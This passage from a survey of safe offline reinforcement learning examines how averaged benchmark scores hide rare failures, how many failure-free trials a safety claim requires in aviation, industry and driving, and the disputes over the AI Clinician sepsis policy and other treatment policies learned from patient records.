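Liu and colleagues list the goals of evaluation in order of importance, and the first is that the agent "must not violate any safety constraints". In their formal definition, the constraint is a limit on expected cost, which has the weaknesses described earlier, so an agent can satisfy it and still take unsafe steps. If each collision cost 1, a limit of 10 would allow an average of ten collisions per trip.

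DSRL still shows much that a reward score alone would miss. On one car task, CPQ earned the highest reward of the seven methods tested, but its cost was 12.5 times the limit. Liu and colleagues explain that small errors in value estimates rarely matter much in ordinary offline learning but can matter a lot when there is a cost limit. If the learner underestimates the cost, it applies almost no penalty, and if it overestimates it, it becomes too cautious to do the task.

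### What recent papers report

Most of the offline papers from 2025 and 2026 discussed here use one of the two benchmarks and its usual averages. *Don't Trade Off Safety* (2025), for example, classifies a policy as safe if its normalized cost is below 1, and reports normalized return and cost for each task. The table shows whether each paper's main score reflects the worst episodes or the number of failures.

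| Paper | Benchmark | Main score | Worst episodes or failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning* | D4RL | Average return | Failures in the maze tasks only |
| *How to Mitigate the Distribution Shift Problem in Robotics Control* | D4RL | Average return | Neither |
| *Don't Trade Off Safety* | DSRL | Average return and cost | Neither |
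| Keswani and colleagues | DSRL | Average return and cost | Neither |
| Yang and colleagues | DSRL | Average return and cost | Neither |
| Fukazawa and colleagues | D4RL with random penalties | Average return and CVaR at 0.1 | Worst tenth |

Six papers are too few to show how common each practice is, but even methods designed for stricter goals often use the standard averages. *FAWAC* (2024), whose method is designed for persistent safety, reports average cost over three limits and three seeds. Keswani and colleagues also use the standard protocol so that others can compare results. The earlier examples of worst-tenth costs and counting episodes over budget came from research on agents that keep collecting new data.

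Any summary can also miss rare failures because the number of test episodes is limited. Keswani and colleagues test each of three training runs in 20 episodes. If every policy failed once in a thousand episodes on average, the chance of no failures in all 60 episodes would be about 94 percent. With the 250 episodes per task that Yang and colleagues use, it would be about 78 percent.

### Why researchers still use averages

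Average return is the right measure for much of this research. Pessimistic offline learners are designed to achieve a high expected return, so an average directly tests whether they work as intended. Because the scoring formula and its reference points are fixed, researchers can also compare a method from 2026 with one from 2020 without rerunning the old one. And in many tasks an occasional failure does little harm, such as when a simulated hopper falls and restarts or a recommender suggests a bad film.

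Averages also take less data to estimate than measures of the worst outcomes. If returns are normally distributed, estimating the average of the worst tenth as precisely as the overall average takes about 3.7 times as many episodes. With only a few training runs, a measure of the worst runs may depend on a single one. Agarwal and colleagues had good reasons to want a summary that can be estimated from a few runs.

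This argument is much stronger for training runs than for test episodes, because training uses most of the computing time and another hundred test episodes in a simulator usually take little. Researchers also already have the return and cost of every episode they average, so they could publish the lowest return, the highest cost and the number of episodes over the cost limit without new experiments. These figures would show common failures, such as a hopper that falls in one episode in ten, but they would not rule out failures that occur once in a thousand episodes, which take far more episodes to detect.

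The table compares the main approaches by what they optimize, how researchers usually evaluate them, and what failures a good result still allows.

| Approach | Objective | Usual measure | Failures a good result allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic offline learning | High expected return from fixed data | D4RL score | Any rate, if the remaining return is high enough |
| Robust planning | High expected return under the worst plausible model | Worst-case expected return | Any rate, if return stays high under every model in the set |
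| Constrained offline learning | High return within a limit on average cost | DSRL reward and normalized cost | Average cost up to the limit, with single episodes above it |
| Tail-risk optimization | High return in the worst fraction α of episodes | CVaR, often at α = 0.1 | Failures much rarer than α, unless each is very costly |
| Asking a mentor | Total added risk that approaches zero | Proven bound on regret relative to the mentor | The mentor's own failures, plus a shrinking extra risk |

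## Tolerable failure rates and the evidence needed to show them

A few hundred test episodes are very unlikely to reveal a failure that happens once in a million episodes. Engineers in aviation and other industries where failures can kill people have long worked with failure-rate limits that low or lower, and have long argued about how to show that a system meets them.

### Limits in aviation, industry and driving

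In *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) calls a failure condition catastrophic if it would kill two or more people, usually with the loss of the airplane. It advises that each such condition should have an average probability of at most about 10⁻⁹ (one in a billion) per flight hour. The limit is about 10⁻⁷ for conditions that could seriously injure or kill a few people, and about 10⁻⁵ for those that cause physical distress and perhaps injuries.

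The figure of 10⁻⁹ comes from accident statistics. According to the aviation magazine Vertical, there were about four accidents per million flight hours in the 1970s, and about a tenth of them involved aircraft systems, or four per 10 million hours. The objective became fewer than one such accident per 10 million hours, or 10⁻⁷ per hour. The International Federation of Airworthiness explains that if a large aircraft has 100 failure conditions that could cause a fatal accident, each can have only a hundredth of that total, or 10⁻⁹ per hour. The limit therefore applies to each failure condition, not to the whole airplane.

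The FAA requires more than a sufficiently low probability of catastrophe. It generally doesn't allow a design in which a single failure could cause a catastrophe, however unlikely that failure is. In one of its examples, a catastrophe requires two failures whose combined probability is 10⁻⁹. The design still doesn't comply, because one of the failures can stay hidden for 1,000 hours and is present 0.4 percent of the time, above a separate limit of 0.1 percent.

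IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems such as emergency shutdowns, has four safety integrity levels (SILs). For functions that work continuously or often, it limits dangerous failures per hour to between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁵ at SIL 1, and each level is ten times stricter than the one before. For functions needed at most once a year, it limits the probability of failing when needed. Pepperl+Fuchs, a maker of industrial electronics, lists this probability as 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ at SIL 1 and 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ at SIL 4. The two scales roughly agree for a function needed once a year. If it fails once in 10,000 demands, it fails when needed about 1.1 × 10⁻⁸ times per hour, close to the hourly limit for SIL 4.

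The usual benchmark for automated cars is the record of human drivers. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) puts US road deaths at 1.1 to 1.4 per 100 million miles since 2014, and at 1.34 in 2022. At an average speed of 25 miles per hour, the 2022 rate is about 3.4 × 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of driving.

| Rate | What it counts | Per hour |
|---|---|---|
| FAA limit for a catastrophic condition | One way in which an airplane's systems can fail | 10⁻⁹ |
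| Objective behind that limit | Accidents from all system failures | 10⁻⁷ |
| Air accidents in the 1970s | Accidents from all causes | 4 × 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 4, continuous use | Dangerous failures of one safety function | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |
| SIL 1, continuous use | Dangerous failures of one safety function | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| US road deaths in 2022, at 25 mph | Deaths from all causes | 3.4 × 10⁻⁷ |

The rate of road deaths is more than 300 times the FAA's limit, but that limit covers only one kind of equipment failure. The road rate is only about three times the objective for all aircraft systems, and less than a tenth of the 1970s air accident rate. Even these comparisons are inexact, because they compare deaths with accidents, and one air accident can kill hundreds of people.

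### The zero-failure rule

Suppose a policy fails with probability p in each independent trial. The probability of no failure in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. If n is large enough to make this 0.05 or less, a policy with a failure rate of p or higher would get through the test at most 5 percent of the time. A tester who sees no failure can then claim, with 95 percent confidence, that the rate is below p. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives

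n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

| Claimed failure rate | Trials needed, all without failure |
|---|---|
| Below 1 in 100 | 299 |
| Below 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| Below 1 in a million | About 3 million |
| Below 1 in a billion | About 3 billion |

These are the smallest tests that can support each claim. The tester needs about 4.7/p trials instead of 3/p if one failure occurs, and about 6.3/p if two occur.

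A policy that meets the limit can easily fail the test. If its true failure rate is 0.0005, half the limit of 0.001, it has only a 22 percent chance of getting through 2,995 trials without a failure. For a 95 percent chance of passing, its failure rate would have to be about 58 times lower than the limit.

### Confidence is not a failure rate

The probability δ that a pessimistic learner's guarantee fails is the probability of an unlucky dataset, not of a catastrophe, so a δ of 0.05 is not comparable to a catastrophe rate of 10⁻⁹. The 5 percent in the zero-failure rule is the same kind of number. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) explains that a 95 percent confidence level means that if researchers repeated the whole experiment many times, 95 percent of the resulting intervals would contain the true rate.

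A claim about safety needs both a failure rate and a confidence level. Showing with confidence 1 − δ that the failure rate is below p takes about ln(1/δ)/p trials without a failure. Lowering δ from 0.05 to 0.001 therefore takes only 2.3 times as many trials, while lowering p by the same factor of 50 takes 50 times as many.

Bad luck also has different consequences for the test and the theorems. A policy that fails ten times as often as the tester claims would pass the zero-failure test about once in 10 trillion attempts, so bad luck mostly lets through policies that are only slightly too dangerous. When the bound in a pessimistic learner's theorem fails, the theorem sets no limit on the catastrophe rate.

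### Ten training runs with fifty episodes each

Suppose a benchmark tests ten training runs of an algorithm for 50 episodes each, and none of the 500 episodes contains a catastrophe. The tester can claim only that the catastrophe rate is below about 0.6 percent, as with the 500 uneventful records of each action earlier. Six catastrophes in a thousand episodes would be far too many in most of the applications that motivate this research.

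Even this claim applies only to the average failure rate of the ten policies. Someone who deploys one of them has 50 episodes of evidence about that policy, which support only the claim that its failure rate is below 5.8 percent.

Evidence for a claim about the algorithm is weaker still, because episodes from the same policy aren't independent samples of what training produces. Suppose one training run in ten yields a policy that fails in 20 percent of episodes, and the others yield policies that never fail. The average failure rate is 2 percent. But if ten runs are tested, there is a 35 percent chance that all of them are good, and the test results would then indicate a rate below 0.6 percent. More episodes per run wouldn't help, because ten good runs can show only that fewer than about 26 percent of runs are bad.

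### Testing for a million years

Software engineers faced this problem long before anyone used learned policies. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers a system that is allowed a 10⁻⁹ probability of failure in a ten-hour mission. That is 10⁻¹⁰ per hour, ten times stricter than the FAA's limit. At that rate, testers would expect to wait about 10¹⁰ hours for the first failure, which is 1.14 million years with one copy of the system and 114 years with 10,000 copies. To claim the rate with 95 percent confidence, they would need to test for about three times as long and see no failures. If the system makes ten decisions per second, the tolerable failure probability per decision is 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁵.

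Fixing faults as they appear doesn't shorten the wait enough. In one program that Butler and Finelli examined, the failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after the first repair to 0.0008 after the sixth. They extended this trend and found that programmers would have to remove 23 faults to reach the target, and that finding the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years.

A system that makes decisions infrequently takes less time to test, provided testers can run it much faster than real time. If it acts once a day and each decision takes a tenth of a second to test, Butler and Finelli's expected test time falls to 1.3 years. But someone still has to check whether each decision was right, which often takes longer than producing it.

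Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reach a similar conclusion with Bayesian statistics. For an observer with no prior knowledge of the failure rate, the probability that a system runs for another t hours without failure, after t₀ hours without one, is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 hours without failure, the chance of another 1,000 is therefore 50 percent. To raise that chance to 95 percent, testers would need 19,000 hours without failure. An observer can make a stronger claim by starting with a stronger belief, but then most of the confidence comes from that belief. Littlewood and Strigini give an example in which testers run a system for 1,000 hours and want even odds that it will last a million. To get those odds, the testers essentially have to believe before the test that the system will last that long.

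Littlewood and Strigini consider even a requirement as strict as 10⁻⁹ failures per hour reasonable for one of many critical systems, because at that rate a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10 percent chance of at least one such failure in 30 years. They note that the aviation requirement excludes software faults. The FAA similarly limits its numerical requirements to hazards that engineers can control statistically, and relies on disciplined development and checking for complex software. A learned policy is also software, so an airplane's certification to 10⁻⁹ is not a precedent for measuring a policy's failure rate at that level.

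IEC 61508 also emphasizes good development practice. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the standard highly recommends statistical testing at SIL 4, but acknowledges that very high reliability is hard to demonstrate that way. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini criticize the lack of agreement about what reliability one can claim after following the recommended practices. Meanwhile, requirements had become stricter. The protection system of a proposed British nuclear reactor was allowed one failure in a billion demands, a hundredth of the rate allowed for an earlier reactor's.

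### Injuries and deaths on the road

Kalra and Paddock apply the zero-failure rule to cars. Automated cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95 percent confidence that their death rate is below the 2013 US rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to drive that far. Estimating the rate to within 20 percent would require observing about 96 deaths over 8.8 billion miles, which would take the same fleet about 400 years.

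When Kalra and Paddock wrote, Google's test cars had driven about 1.3 million miles. Google's project became Waymo, whose cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. Waymo compares its crashes with those of human drivers on similar streets in the same areas:

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82 percent |
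| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95 percent |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82 percent |

The evidence on injuries is strong. The percentages imply about three crashes with a serious injury or death, where human drivers would have had about 58. Allowing for chance, the 95 percent upper limit for three observed crashes is about 7.8, still less than a seventh of the human figure. But the count might rise, because Waymo marks a crash's severity as unknown when it can't get the police report in time.

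An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, described in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), used about 50 million of Waymo's miles and found 81 percent fewer injury crashes and 68 percent fewer crashes that people would normally report to the police. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) points out that Waymo's cars didn't drive on freeways without a human during the study period, and that they often travel empty, so there are fewer people to injure. Waymo replies that it counts injuries to anyone involved, including pedestrians and people in other cars. Empty seats are also unlikely to explain most of the difference, because airbags deploy even in an empty Waymo, and crashes with airbag deployment fell by as much as injury crashes.

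Waymo reports no comparison for deaths alone because it hasn't driven far enough to detect a statistically significant difference. Its mileage is almost exactly Kalra and Paddock's 275 million, but that number applies only if nobody dies. With one death, the same claim would require about 435 million miles, and with two, about 578 million. The national death rate is also a poor benchmark for a fleet that drives mostly on city streets in a few places.

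Injury rates are much easier to test than death rates because injuries are more common. Kalra and Paddock's figures show about 70 times as many reported injuries as deaths on American roads, so about 4 million miles without an injury would be enough to claim an injury rate below that of human drivers. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) reports that researchers had already found 80 percent fewer injury crashes than with human drivers after 7.1 million of Waymo's miles. But a low injury rate doesn't imply an equally low death rate, since a rare fault might cause few crashes and make most of them fatal.

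These comparisons also depend on consistent units. US police recorded about 5.9 million crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles in 2022, or 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. Waymo counts how many of its own vehicles crash, so comparing its rate with 1.9 instead of 3.3 would make Waymo look much worse.

### Replacing trials with assumptions

Simulation makes it practical to run many trials. *TeraSim* (2025) describes a traffic simulator and reports about 6,000 test episodes of the driving software Autoware Universe. The estimated crash rate was 0.00416 per mile, about 2,000 times the rate the paper gives for human drivers. A rate that high is easy to measure, but it would take at least 1.6 million simulated miles without a crash to show that software crashes less often than human drivers. The result would hold on real roads only if the simulated traffic behaved realistically.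 Littlewood and Strigini noted in 2011 that faster computers had made very long tests feasible, but that in such tests more of the doubt concerns the test equipment and the method for deciding whether each result is correct.

*Importance sampling* makes dangerous conditions more common in a simulator and gives results from those conditions less weight to compensate. Suppose one trip in 10,000 meets ice, and a car crashes on a tenth of those trips, for an overall crash rate of one in 100,000. Estimating that rate to within 20 percent requires about 96 crashes, or 9.6 million ordinary trips. If the simulator puts ice on half of all trips and counts each icy crash as 0.0002 of a crash, about 1,900 trips are enough.

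This works only if the tester knows how common ice is and where the car is likely to fail. About 950 of the 1,900 trips have no ice. If none of them ends in a crash, the tester can claim only that the crash rate without ice is below about 0.3 percent. That is 300 times the rate the test was supposed to measure, so the tester has to assume that the car rarely crashes without ice.

*Adversarial search* looks for situations in which the policy fails. A second program might vary the weather, the starting position and the behavior of other drivers, and keep the changes that bring the car closest to a crash. If failures are too rare to guide the search, the program can first learn from the failures of earlier, weaker versions of the policy. This assumes that the final version fails in similar situations.

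One failure found this way proves that the policy can fail, which may be enough reason for a designer to reject it, but it doesn't show how often such situations occur. If the search finds nothing, the tester can conclude that the policy has no serious failures only by assuming that the search would have found them. Testers can estimate a failure rate by combining search with importance sampling, but only if every possible failure has some chance of appearing in the test and they know how common each situation is in reality.

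Testers can also extrapolate from near-failures. Suppose a car brakes harder than 5 m/s² on one trip in 100, harder than 6 on one in 1,000 and harder than 7 on one in 10,000. If this pattern continues, the car will need to brake harder than 9 on one trip in a million. That is about the limit of its tyres on a dry road, so the tester can estimate a one-in-a-million crash rate from tens of thousands of trips. Testers of language models can similarly score how close each sampled prompt comes to producing a forbidden answer, then extrapolate from the highest scores to the much larger number of prompts that users will send.

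The extrapolation assumes that the pattern continues beyond the data and that failures are extreme values of whatever is being measured. If the car fails to recognize a pedestrian, it won't brake at all, and testers can't predict this from the braking records. Littlewood and Strigini raise the same objection about software in general. They argue that programs fail because of particular combinations of events rather than too much of some measurable stress, so testers can't assume that small changes in the input have small effects.

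Engineers can also combine the failure rates of separate parts. If two backup systems each fail once in 100,000 hours, and their failures are independent, the chance that both fail during the same one-hour flight is 10⁻¹⁰. Testing each system for 300,000 hours would replace 30 billion hours of testing the pair. Aircraft designers can support such low rates for hardware this way. For software, Butler and Finelli argue that nobody can establish independence by experiment at these levels, and Littlewood and Strigini note that separately written programs tend to fail on the same difficult inputs. Two policies trained on the same records might likewise both choose a dangerous action because the records don't contain its failures.

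A formal proof can replace trials for the property it covers. In the two-action problem, if we prove that the policy takes the safe action in every state, we don't need to test which action it chooses. We would still need evidence that the action is safe. Littlewood and Strigini write that we can doubt a proof because it may contain mistakes or because the formal model may differ from the real world. They expected better techniques to greatly reduce the mistakes, but not to remove the differences. For example, a proof about a car that assumes dry roads doesn't show how the car will behave in the rain.

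### Software updates and changing conditions

Every count of trials assumes that the system and its surroundings stay the same. In a mailing-list post titled *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, Koopman (2025) calls Kalra and Paddock's paper dated, partly because each software update and each change in the surroundings may invalidate earlier mileage. Ladkin (2025) replies under the same title that neither the paper's questions nor its calculations are out of date. Both can be right, because the arithmetic is correct but updates and new surroundings make it harder to collect enough trials of one unchanged system.

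Waymo combines the miles driven by all its software versions because each version alone has too few for a reliable comparison. It uses a separate review to decide whether each new version is ready. Suppose a fleet's 270 million miles came from 27 versions that drove 10 million miles each. If no deaths occurred in the latest version's miles, they would support a claim that its death rate is below 30 per 100 million miles, which is about 27 times the human rate. If that version's death rate were ten times that of the others, the fleet's average would rise by only a third.

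To count miles driven before an update, a tester has to assume that the update didn't make the system worse. Littlewood and Strigini warn that there is no limit to the damage a bad repair can do, and that only a long run without failures can show that the repair introduced no new fault. For someone who knows only that all n attempts so far have succeeded, they give the expected probability that the next one succeeds as (n + 1)/(n + 2). They apply this formula to software development methods, but it fits updates as well. After 50 harmless updates, the next one still has about a 2 percent chance of doing harm.

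New conditions cause the same problem even if the software doesn't change. Waymo's figures come from cities without much snow, so they provide little evidence about driving in a snowstorm. The policy itself can also change the conditions, for instance if other drivers learn that an automated car always gives way and start cutting in front of it.

A policy trained offline has an advantage here because it stays fixed until someone retrains it, so evidence from its trials can accumulate as long as the conditions don't change. An agent that keeps learning after deployment may have a different policy after every update, so earlier trials count only if something else ensures that learning can't make it more dangerous.

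## Treatment policies learned from patient records

Testing a new treatment policy on patients could kill some of them, so researchers train such policies on old records and use other records to estimate how patients would have fared. Much of this work concerns sepsis, in which the body's response to an infection damages its organs. Doctors usually raise a septic patient's blood pressure with intravenous fluids and then, if necessary, with vasopressors, drugs that narrow the blood vessels. Too much of either can do harm. *Artificial intelligence in health care* puts hospital mortality from septic shock, the severe form, at over 40 percent, and says the right balance between the two treatments is still debated.

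### The AI Clinician

The best-known learned policy for sepsis is the AI Clinician, from Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2018), *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*. Its developers started with 17,083 intensive care admissions at a Boston hospital, from a public database called MIMIC-III. They trained on 80 percent of these and used the rest to choose between versions. They then tested the chosen version on 79,073 admissions to 128 other American units. The method works as follows:

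1. Divide up to 72 hours of each patient's record into four-hour blocks, each with 48 variables such as age, blood pressure and laboratory results.
2. Group similar blocks into 750 clusters and treat each cluster as a state. Add two absorbing states, one for death and one for discharge.
3. Sort the doses of fluid and of vasopressor into five levels each, from none to the highest quarter. This gives 25 possible actions.
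4. Count how often each action in each state led to each next state, and drop transitions that occur fewer than five times.
5. Give a reward of +100 if the patient survives and −100 if the patient dies, and compute the policy with the highest expected return, with γ = 0.99.

With a reward of 100 for survival, −100 for death and 0 for everything else, the expected return without discounting is 100 − 200m, where m is the mortality rate. Maximizing return is then the same as minimizing the probability of death, so a guarantee about return would also be a guarantee about the risk of death. A stroke or kidney failure that the patient survives does not reduce the return.

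Dropping rare transitions keeps the policy from recommending doses that doctors almost never chose, much as pessimism would. Taken literally, the rule can also delete rare outcomes. If a dose in some state led directly to death only four times, the model would contain none of those deaths.

Komorowski and colleagues built 500 versions of the policy from different clusterings and picked the one with the highest 95 percent lower bound on its estimated value. This also resembles pessimism, but the highest of 500 bounds is likely to be too high by chance, so the second database is a fairer test. There, the policy's estimated value was 84.5, compared with 56.9 for the doctors. It recommended less fluid on average and more vasopressor. Patients would have received vasopressors 30 percent of the time instead of 17 percent.

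### Estimating survival under doses that doctors did not give

These values come from importance weighting, which gives more weight to patients whose treatment resembles what the new policy would have chosen. Let π_b(a|s) be the probability that doctors choose action a in state s, and π_e(a|s) the probability that the new policy does. A patient's weight is the product over all decisions t of

π_e(aₜ|sₜ) / π_b(aₜ|sₜ)

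Suppose the records contain 1,000 patients with two decisions each, and doctors give a high dose 10 percent of the time at each decision. The new policy always gives the high dose. About 10 patients received it both times, and each has a weight of 1/(0.1 × 0.1) = 100, while the other 990 have a weight of zero. Weighted importance sampling, the version used for the AI Clinician, divides by the sum of the weights, so the estimated mortality is the share of those 10 patients who died. If the policy's true mortality is 20 percent, there is an 11 percent chance that none of the 10 died, which would make the estimate zero. With a third decision, only about one patient's treatment would match the policy.

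The effective sample size is the number of equally weighted patients that would give about the same precision. A common formula is

(Σ w)² / Σ w²

which gives 10 in this example. It can be small even when no weight is zero. If one patient has a weight of 100 and 99 others have a weight of 1, the effective sample size is about 4.

*Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, 2018) measured the severity of this problem in sepsis records from the same Boston database, also grouped into 750 states. Three of the AI Clinician's developers co-wrote the paper. Of 3,855 test patients, an average of only 25 had received exactly the treatments that the learned policy recommended. Their stays were also unusually short, averaging 3.7 four-hour intervals instead of 13. Even a policy that always picked the doctors' most common action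 matched only 167 patients.

With 25 patients and a mortality rate near 20 percent, the standard error of the estimated mortality rate is about 8 percentage points. Even if none of the 25 had a particular serious complication, its true rate could still be as high as about 11 percent.

The AI Clinician's developers avoided weights of zero by evaluating a softened policy, which takes the recommended action 99 percent of the time and another action 1 percent of the time. Every patient then has some weight, but if the 1 percent is spread evenly over the other 24 actions, one disagreement lowers a patient's weight by a factor of about 2,400, other things being equal. If 25 patients match completely and the other 3,830 each differ at only one decision, the effective sample size rises only from 25 to about 28.

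### The critics and the developers' reply

Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019), in *Does the “Artificial Intelligence Clinician” learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, noticed that in the AI Clinician's published results, a policy of never giving either treatment had a higher estimated value than the doctors' policy in most of the 500 versions. Gottesman and colleagues had found the same with one of their estimators.

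In a hypothetical group of 100 patients, 80 are mildly ill, receive no drugs and survive. The other 20 are severely ill and always receive drugs, and half of them die, so mortality under the doctors' treatment is 10 percent. A policy of never giving drugs matches the doctors' decisions only in the 80 mild cases. An estimate based only on those cases puts the policy's mortality at zero, even though the records don't show what would happen to the severely ill without drugs. A pessimistic estimate would include the severely ill and assume that they would all die.

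Jeter and colleagues argue that the AI Clinician can benefit from the same bias by differing from the doctors in difficult cases, since deaths in those cases then hardly count in its evaluation. They also object to the four-hour blocks. If a patient's blood pressure drops and a vasopressor restores it within one block, the record can show a normal average pressure and a vasopressor dose. The agent could learn from such records to give the drug to patients who don't need it. When Jeter and colleagues re-created the system, it recommended no treatment for one patient during hours of low blood pressure.

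In *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019) reply that the system is a proof of concept and far from ready to treat patients. They point out that the critics used a model of their own and only the 5,366 patients who had received both treatments. They call the single patient cherry-picked, and suspect the circumstances were unusual because the doctors had also tolerated very low blood pressure for more than ten hours. These are good reasons not to treat the re-creation as a test of the original system.

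The reply is less convincing about the evaluation. Komorowski and colleagues agree that the estimate for the no-drug policy covers only the healthiest patients, but argue that the AI Clinician can't have this problem because it recommends more vasopressor than doctors give. However, the sickest patients can still drop out of its estimate wherever it disagrees with their doctors, so the patients who match its recommendations may not be typical.

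The size of the estimated benefit is another reason for doubt. The Boston records average about 14 blocks per patient, so discounting reduces a final reward to about 88 percent of its value. On that basis, the doctors' value of 56.9 corresponds to a mortality of about 18 percent, close to the 16.4 percent in-hospital mortality in the second database. The AI Clinician's 84.5 corresponds to about 2 percent. It is hard to believe that different doses of fluid and vasopressor would prevent almost nine in ten deaths.

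The developers also defend the policy's individual recommendations by saying that doctors make those choices fairly often. More than 5 percent of patients had received the recommended action in 513 of the 750 states, and 5 percent or less had received it in the other 237. An average state has about 260 recorded decisions in the training data, so 5 percent is about 13 records. Thirteen records without a death would still be compatible with a death rate of 20 percent.

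The remaining evidence for the AI Clinician was a plot showing that mortality was lowest when the doctors' dose matched the recommended one. Gottesman and colleagues obtained similar U-shaped plots for a policy that chose treatments at random and for one that never treated anyone. Sicker patients receive larger doses and die more often, so mortality rises with the gap between the actual dose and almost any low recommendation. In their reply, the developers noted another flaw in their plot. It averages each patient's gaps, so a patient who received a litre too much fluid and later a litre too little counts as a perfect match.

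Learned recommendations can also depend heavily on arbitrary choices. When Gottesman and colleagues grouped patients into 100 states and repeated the clustering from different random starting points, the resulting policies agreed with the original policy on only 26 percent of treatment choices.

### Counting hazardous doses

One can check a policy for known dangers by looking at what it recommends for recorded patients, without estimating survival. Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022) did this for the AI Clinician in *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*. The group, which includes several of the AI Clinician's developers, used expert opinion and the medical literature to define four hazardous scenarios. The table shows how often doctors acted hazardously when the patient's condition made each scenario possible. Central venous pressure is a rough indicator of how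 much fluid is in the circulation.

| Patient's condition | Hazardous action | Decisions at risk | Hazardous decisions by doctors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low blood pressure | No vasopressor and little or no fluid | 29,089 | 15,630 (54 percent) |
| High blood pressure | Maximum vasopressor | 118,869 | 2,986 (2.5 percent) |
| Low blood pressure and low central venous pressure | No fluid | 661 | 356 (54 percent) |
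| Normal blood pressure, high central venous pressure and much accumulated fluid | Maximum fluid | 9,409 | 3,517 (37 percent) |

The doctors' counts add up to 22,489, while the paper gives a total of 21,489. Decisions that fit two scenarios may explain the difference.

Festor and colleagues then retrained the policy with a penalty of 30 points for each hazardous decision in the data. They found the size of the penalty by trial and error. The three totals below are out of 984,269 recorded decision points.

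| Policy | Hazardous decisions | Share of all decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 21,489 | 2.18 percent |
| Original AI Clinician | 20,079 | 2.04 percent |
| Retrained AI Clinician | 18,929 | 1.92 percent |

The retrained policy made 12 percent fewer hazardous recommendations than the doctors and 6 percent fewer than the original policy. The improvement is small, given that the penalty targeted exactly these decisions. At 1.92 percent per decision, a patient with 14 independent decisions would have a 24 percent chance of at least one hazardous recommendation.

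The size of the penalty may explain why so many remain. If survival and death are still worth +100 and −100, they differ by 200 points, so, ignoring discounting, the agent will accept a penalty of 30 whenever it expects the dose to raise the chance of survival by more than 15 percentage points. Grouping patients into states would weaken the penalty further, because everyone in a state gets the same recommendation. If a tenth of the records for a dose in a state meet the definition of a hazard, the average penalty for that dose is 3 points.

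Festor and colleagues also estimated values of 99.5 for the original policy, 90 for the retrained one and 0 for the doctors. They conclude that retraining made the policy safer without much loss of performance. But with rewards of +100 and −100, a value of 99.5 would mean that almost nobody dies, and a value of 0 would mean that about half of patients die, whereas 18.9 percent died within 90 days in the original Boston data. The counts are better evidence than the values because they need no assumption about what would have happened to patients under other doses.

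The counts are also limited because four scenarios don't cover every dangerous dose, and some of the doctors' decisions may have been right. For instance, a patient with bleeding around the brain may need unusually high blood pressure, and a dying patient may be receiving only comfort care. Festor and colleagues tried to exclude patients whose active treatment had ended, but say some probably remained.

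### Medical dead-ends

In *Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments*, Fatemi, Killian and colleagues (2021) try to learn which treatments to avoid instead of which is best. They define a medical dead-end as a state from which death is certain whatever treatment follows. It is similar to the irrecoverable states discussed under penalties. A patient may spend hours in a dead-end before dying, so the treatment that caused the dead-end can come long before the recorded death.

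Their method trains two value functions without discounting. One uses a reward of −1 for death and 0 for everything else. If Q_D(s, a) is the highest expected return under this reward after treatment a in state s, then −Q_D(s, a) is the lowest achievable probability of death. It equals 1 for every treatment if the patient is in a dead-end. The other value function, Q_R, uses a reward of +1 for recovery and 0 for everything else, and serves as a check. Fatemi and colleagues then limit how often a policy may choose each treatment:

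π(a|s) ≤ 1 + Q_D(s, a)

If a treatment leads to a dead-end or immediate death at least 80 percent of the time, the policy may choose it at most 20 percent of the time. This rules out treatments that are certain to kill, but it hardly restricts treatments that are rarely dangerous. If failure in the two-action problem counted as death, the rule would let a policy choose the risky action 99.9 percent of the time.

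The rule also requires exact values, but a learner has only estimates. Fatemi and colleagues trained networks on sepsis records and raised a red flag for a state when the median treatment had an estimated Q_D of −0.25 or lower and an estimated Q_R of 0.75 or lower. The Q_D threshold corresponds to an estimated 25 percent risk of death, so a red flag is a warning that does not prove the state is a dead-end.

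The test data contained 282 patients who died and 2,660 who survived. Up to 48 hours before death, the method identified 2.7 percent of the patients who died (about 8) as being in a dead-end, with a false-positive rate of 0.2 percent (about 5 survivors). Longer-lasting flags separated the groups better. About 33 percent of patients who died had a red flag for more than eight hours, compared with 0.5 percent of survivors.

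Of the treatments given to patients 24 hours before they died, the method also flagged more than 12 percent as harmful, with a false-positive rate of 0.6 percent. This figure is closer to a count of harmful doses than an estimate of survival is, but it relies on the same model to define harm and to detect it. Fatemi and colleagues did not have clinicians review the flagged treatments, and they warn against using the method alone to decide on treatment.

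### Pessimistic methods applied to sepsis

Gottesman and colleagues found that learned policies tended to recommend minimal treatment for the sickest patients. Almost all such patients in the records had received aggressive treatment and many had died, so minimal treatment, which had rarely been tried, looked better. Ordinary learners can make dangerous mistakes of this kind, which pessimism is designed to prevent.

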